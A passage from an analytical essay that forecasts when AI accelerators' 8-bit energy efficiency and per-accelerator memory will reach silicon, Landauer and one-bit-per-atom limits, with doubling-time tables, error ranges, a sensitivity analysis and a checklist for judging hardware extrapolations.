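The same two chips differ much less in 16-bit arithmetic. Operations per joule rose from 1.4 × 10^12 to 1.7 × 10^12, a gain of 23%, which implies a doubling time of 13.4 years. Rubin is behind Meta's MTIA chip, for which Epoch AI listed up to 2.1 × 10^12 in 2024. As with 32-bit speed, designers have moved silicon to circuits for shorter numbers. The H100 is twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, while Rubin is 4.4 times as fast. Part of the 8-bit gain therefore comes from a reallocation that designers cannot repeat for long, so the 8-bit doubling time of 2.7 years may be optimistic.

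### From doublings to dates

1. The silicon ceiling is 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule. Numbers twice as long take about four times the energy, so the 8-bit ceiling is 1.2 × 10^15.
2. That is 168 times Rubin's efficiency, or 7.4 doublings.
3. Forethought reasons that an 8-bit operation takes in two numbers and puts out one, which loses 8 bits, and rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. The Landauer limit is then about 3 × 10^19 operations per joule.
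4. That is 4.3 million times Rubin's efficiency, or 22.0 doublings.

| Limit | Doublings left | Years at T = 2 | Years at T = 2.7 | Years at T = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silicon ceiling | 7.4 | 14.8 (2042) | 20.0 (2047) | 22.2 (2049) |
| Landauer limit, 10 erasures per operation | 22.0 | 44.1 (2071) | 59.5 (2086) | 66.1 (2093) |

Rounder inputs give nearly the same answers. A factor of 200 is 7.6 doublings, or about 21 years at 2.7 years each, and 6.5 orders of magnitude is 21.6 doublings, or about 58 years.

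The Landauer dates are less certain because, as *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) warns, a limit in bit operations can be compared only roughly with an efficiency in floating-point operations. If each floating-point operation erased 300 bits, roughly one for each gate it passes through today, the limit would be 26 times lower and the trend would reach it in 2074. The trend would also have to continue for nearly four decades after silicon reached its ceiling, on a technology with no record to extrapolate.

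### Adding the random-walk error

The error formula needs a yearly volatility, K, which nobody seems to have published for energy efficiency. Farmer and Lafond found that across 53 technologies K was about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement, measured in natural logarithms. A doubling time of 2.7 years is a rate of 0.257, so K is about 0.215. This assumes that their relationship, which comes from cost data, also holds for efficiency. The 2.7-year figure is based on about 15 years of data.

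The interval of dates runs from the year the top of the 95% band reaches the ceiling to the year the bottom does.

| Sources of error included | 95% range for the silicon ceiling |
|---|---|
| Random shocks and error in the growth rate | 2039–2067 |
| The same, with squared errors doubled to match the hindcasts | 2037–2090 |
| The same, with the ceiling itself uncertain by 0.7 orders of magnitude | 2033–2094 |

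The central date of 2047 is much closer to the early end of the range than to the late end, because if growth is slow, the bottom of the band takes a long time to reach the ceiling and the band keeps widening in the meantime. For the Landauer limit, the central date is 2086, and the range with doubled squared errors is 2061 to 2192. Giving the central date without that range would badly overstate its precision.

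### Memory per accelerator

Rubin has 288 gigabytes of memory, or 2.3 × 10^12 bits. Epoch AI found that the memory capacity of machine learning hardware doubled about every 4 years from 2010 to 2023, with a range of 3 to 6 years. The capacity of Google's TPUs has doubled faster, every 2.2 years.

The faster rate is unlikely to last, because much of the recent growth came from adding silicon. According to *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026), the maximum high-bandwidth memory on an NVIDIA accelerator rose from 32 gigabytes with the 2016 generation of memory to 512 gigabytes with the 2026 generation. Denser memory chips accounted for two of those four doublings, taller stacks for one, and more stacks per accelerator for one. Ma and Patterson also note that quadrupling the density of a DRAM chip used to take three to six years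 and now takes more than ten.

A roadmap from KAIST, a Korean research institute, is the best available stand-in for a device limit. heise online's *15,000 watts* describes the roadmap's accelerator with 32 stacks of seventh-generation high-bandwidth memory, which would hold 6 terabytes. Blocks and Files' *Four more HBM generations to arrive* dates that generation to 2035 and reports that the next one, in 2038, would have the same maximum height of 24 chips. Tom's Hardware's *HBM development roadmap revealed* says the roadmap is hypothetical and not any company's plan. The roadmap therefore shows where today's approach becomes difficult, which is a much less firm limit than the silicon ceiling.

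The limit of one bit per atom takes a short calculation:

1. TweakTown's *Future of next-gen HBM* gives KAIST's dimensions for Rubin: 2,194 square millimetres for the interposer and 728 for each processor die. With two dies, about 738 square millimetres remain for memory.
2. Stacks of this generation are about 0.775 millimetres tall, so the memory fills about 570 cubic millimetres.
3. Silicon has 50 atoms per cubic nanometre, which makes 2.9 × 10^22 atoms.
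4. The memory therefore uses about 12 billion atoms per bit, and one bit per atom is 33.5 doublings away.

| Limit | Doublings left | Years at T = 2.2 | Years at T = 4 | Years at T = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 terabytes per accelerator | 4.4 | 9.6 (2037) | 17.5 (2044) | 26.3 (2053) |
| One bit per atom | 33.5 | 73.8 (2101) | 134 (2161) | 201 (2228) |

The same error method, applied to a 4-year doubling time and 13 years of data, gives a 95% range of 2035 to 2096 for reaching 6 terabytes. This range does not allow for error in the limit.

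The forecast growth in memory is much smaller per kilowatt, because KAIST's accelerator would draw 15 kilowatts. Rubin has about 125 gigabytes per kilowatt and the future design would have 400, a 3.2-fold increase. Cost may be an even bigger obstacle. Ma and Patterson report that the price of a gigabyte of high-bandwidth memory rose 35% between 2023 and 2025, before the shortage of 2026. Even at a constant price per gigabyte, 6 terabytes would cost 21 times as much as Rubin's memory.

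Flash memory could raise capacity faster than the trend. Ma and Patterson describe stacks of flash that would hold 512 gigabytes each. Replacing four of Rubin's eight memory stacks with them would raise its capacity to about 2.2 terabytes, equal to nearly 12 years of growth at one doubling every 4 years. But flash wears out when rewritten and responds slowly, so it suits a model's fixed parameters better than the changing record of a conversation.

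### Why the two forecasts differ

Physical limits allow 33.5 more doublings for memory and 22.0 for energy efficiency, but known devices allow only 4.4 for memory and 7.4 for energy efficiency. A forecaster who looked only at physical limits would conclude that memory was the safer trend to extend. DRAM needs billions of atoms per bit to hold a readable charge, and nobody has a practical way around that.

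As in Lloyd's example, a very large memory would need far more bandwidth. NVIDIA lists the memory bandwidth of its Rubin chip as 19.2 terabytes per second, down from 22 in an earlier specification. At that rate, the chip can read its whole memory in 15 milliseconds, but reading one bit from every atom in the same memory stacks would take about six years.

Some forecasts, such as when one accelerator could run a much larger model at the same power, depend on both efficiency and memory, so the date is the later of the two. If the model needs 20 times Rubin's operations per joule and 20 times its memory, efficiency reaches that level around 2039 and memory around 2044. If it needs 100 times as much of both, efficiency reaches that level around 2045, still below the silicon ceiling, but the memory required would be nearly five times that of KAIST's design.

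The error formula gives about a 78% chance that efficiency will have risen 20-fold by 2044 and a 50% chance for memory. If the two are independent, the chance of having both by then is about 39%. If shared causes, such as a fall in spending on AI, affect both, the chance is closer to 50%.

Developers can keep spreading models over more accelerators instead of waiting. But Ma and Patterson point out that the chips must then exchange many small messages, so network delays slow each response. More accelerators may not be available either, since limited packaging capacity has repeatedly held back production, according to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026). For language models, the memory forecast therefore deserves at least as much attention as the efficiency forecast.

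### How the date moves when an input changes

Each row changes the energy forecast in the way described and keeps the other inputs.

| Case | Doublings | Years | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline: 8-bit, silicon ceiling, doubling every 2.7 years | 7.4 | 20 | 2047 |
| Growth rate: doubling every 2 years | 7.4 | 15 | 2042 |
| Limit: ceiling five times lower | 5.1 | 14 | 2041 |
| Limit: ceiling five times higher | 9.7 | 26 | 2053 |
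| Limit: Landauer, 10 erasures per operation | 22.0 | 59 | 2086 |
| Format: 4-bit | 8.4 | 23 | 2050 |
| Format: 16-bit | 7.5 | 20 | 2047 |
| Format: 16-bit, at the pace from H100 to Rubin | 7.5 | 101 | 2128 |
| Research effort constant, silicon ceiling | 7.4 | 32 | 2059 |
| Research effort constant, Landauer limit | 22.0 | 344 | 2371 |

The number format barely affects the forecast if the doubling time stays the same, because the starting value and the ceiling shift together, but it affects the forecast greatly if the forecaster also takes the growth rate from that format's own record. The 4-bit row uses Rubin's 35 × 10^15 operations per second. NVIDIA also advertises 50 × 10^15, but its specification marks that figure as "sparse", meaning it counts operations the chip skips because a value is close to zero.

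The constant-effort rows assume that each doubling is 14% harder than the one before, as the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply for transistors. This adds 12 years to the nearer date and 285 to the farther one. Forecasting from production instead of time would not provide an independent check on the growth rate, because Lafond and colleagues found that the errors of Wright's law, which uses production, and Moore's law, which uses time, had the same sign and a similar size in the vast majority of cases.

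### A conditional forecast

If 8-bit operations per joule keep doubling every 2.7 years, energy efficiency will reach its ceiling around 2047, with a 95% range of 2033 to 2094. This assumes that chips continue to use irreversible silicon logic, that research effort keeps growing at its past rate, and that chip making is not generally restricted. If memory per accelerator doubles every 4 years, it will reach 6 terabytes around 2044. Because memory grows more slowly than efficiency, tasks that need large gains in both will usually have to wait for memory.

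| Assumption | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Efficiency doubles every 2.7 years | No chip on sale at the end of 2035 beats Rubin's 7 × 10^12 8-bit operations per joule |
| The silicon ceiling is near 1.2 × 10^15 | A silicon chip with ordinary, irreversible logic exceeds it, or supply voltages stop falling well above 0.5 volts |
| Chips keep using irreversible silicon logic | A reversible or non-silicon processor wins a large share of AI computing |
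| 8-bit arithmetic remains a useful measure | Developers run most large models in another format |
| Research effort grows about 7% a year | Chip companies' research spending, divided by researchers' wages, is flat for five years |
| Memory doubles every 4 years | Leading accelerators have less than 350 gigabytes at the end of 2030, when the trend gives 576 |
| No general restriction on chip making | Governments agree on limits that cover all the leading manufacturers |

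The first test takes nine years because the error band is wide. With squared errors doubled, even if progress stopped completely in 2026, the figures would stay inside the 95% band until late 2035. Supply voltage and research spending could give an earlier sign of a halt. The memory trend can also be tested early. Blocks and Files reports that NVIDIA's Feynman accelerator, due in 2028 or 2029, should carry 400 to 500 gigabytes, and the 4-year trend gives 407 at the end of 2028 and 484 a year later.

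### A checklist for someone else's extrapolation

1. Recalculate the doubling time from the growth rate. If the two disagree, find out which one the forecast used.
2. Check that the first and last chips in the record use the same number format, and that neither figure counts skipped operations.
3. Look for a unit that has grown. An "accelerator" may have become several chips with several times the power.
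4. Separate better hardware from more hardware. Epoch AI estimates that the total memory bandwidth of AI chips shipped since 2022 has grown 4.1-fold a year, while bandwidth per accelerator historically doubled about every four years.
5. Make sure that the limit counts the same thing as the trend. Bit erasures are not floating-point operations.
6. Ask which device limit comes first, and what technology would carry the trend past it.
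7. Look for a range of dates that widens with distance and includes error in the growth rate.
8. Work out how much research, money and memory the forecast needs, even if it mentions none of them.
9. Find an observation in the next ten years that would count against the forecast. If there is none, the date is an illustration of the arithmetic and not a prediction.
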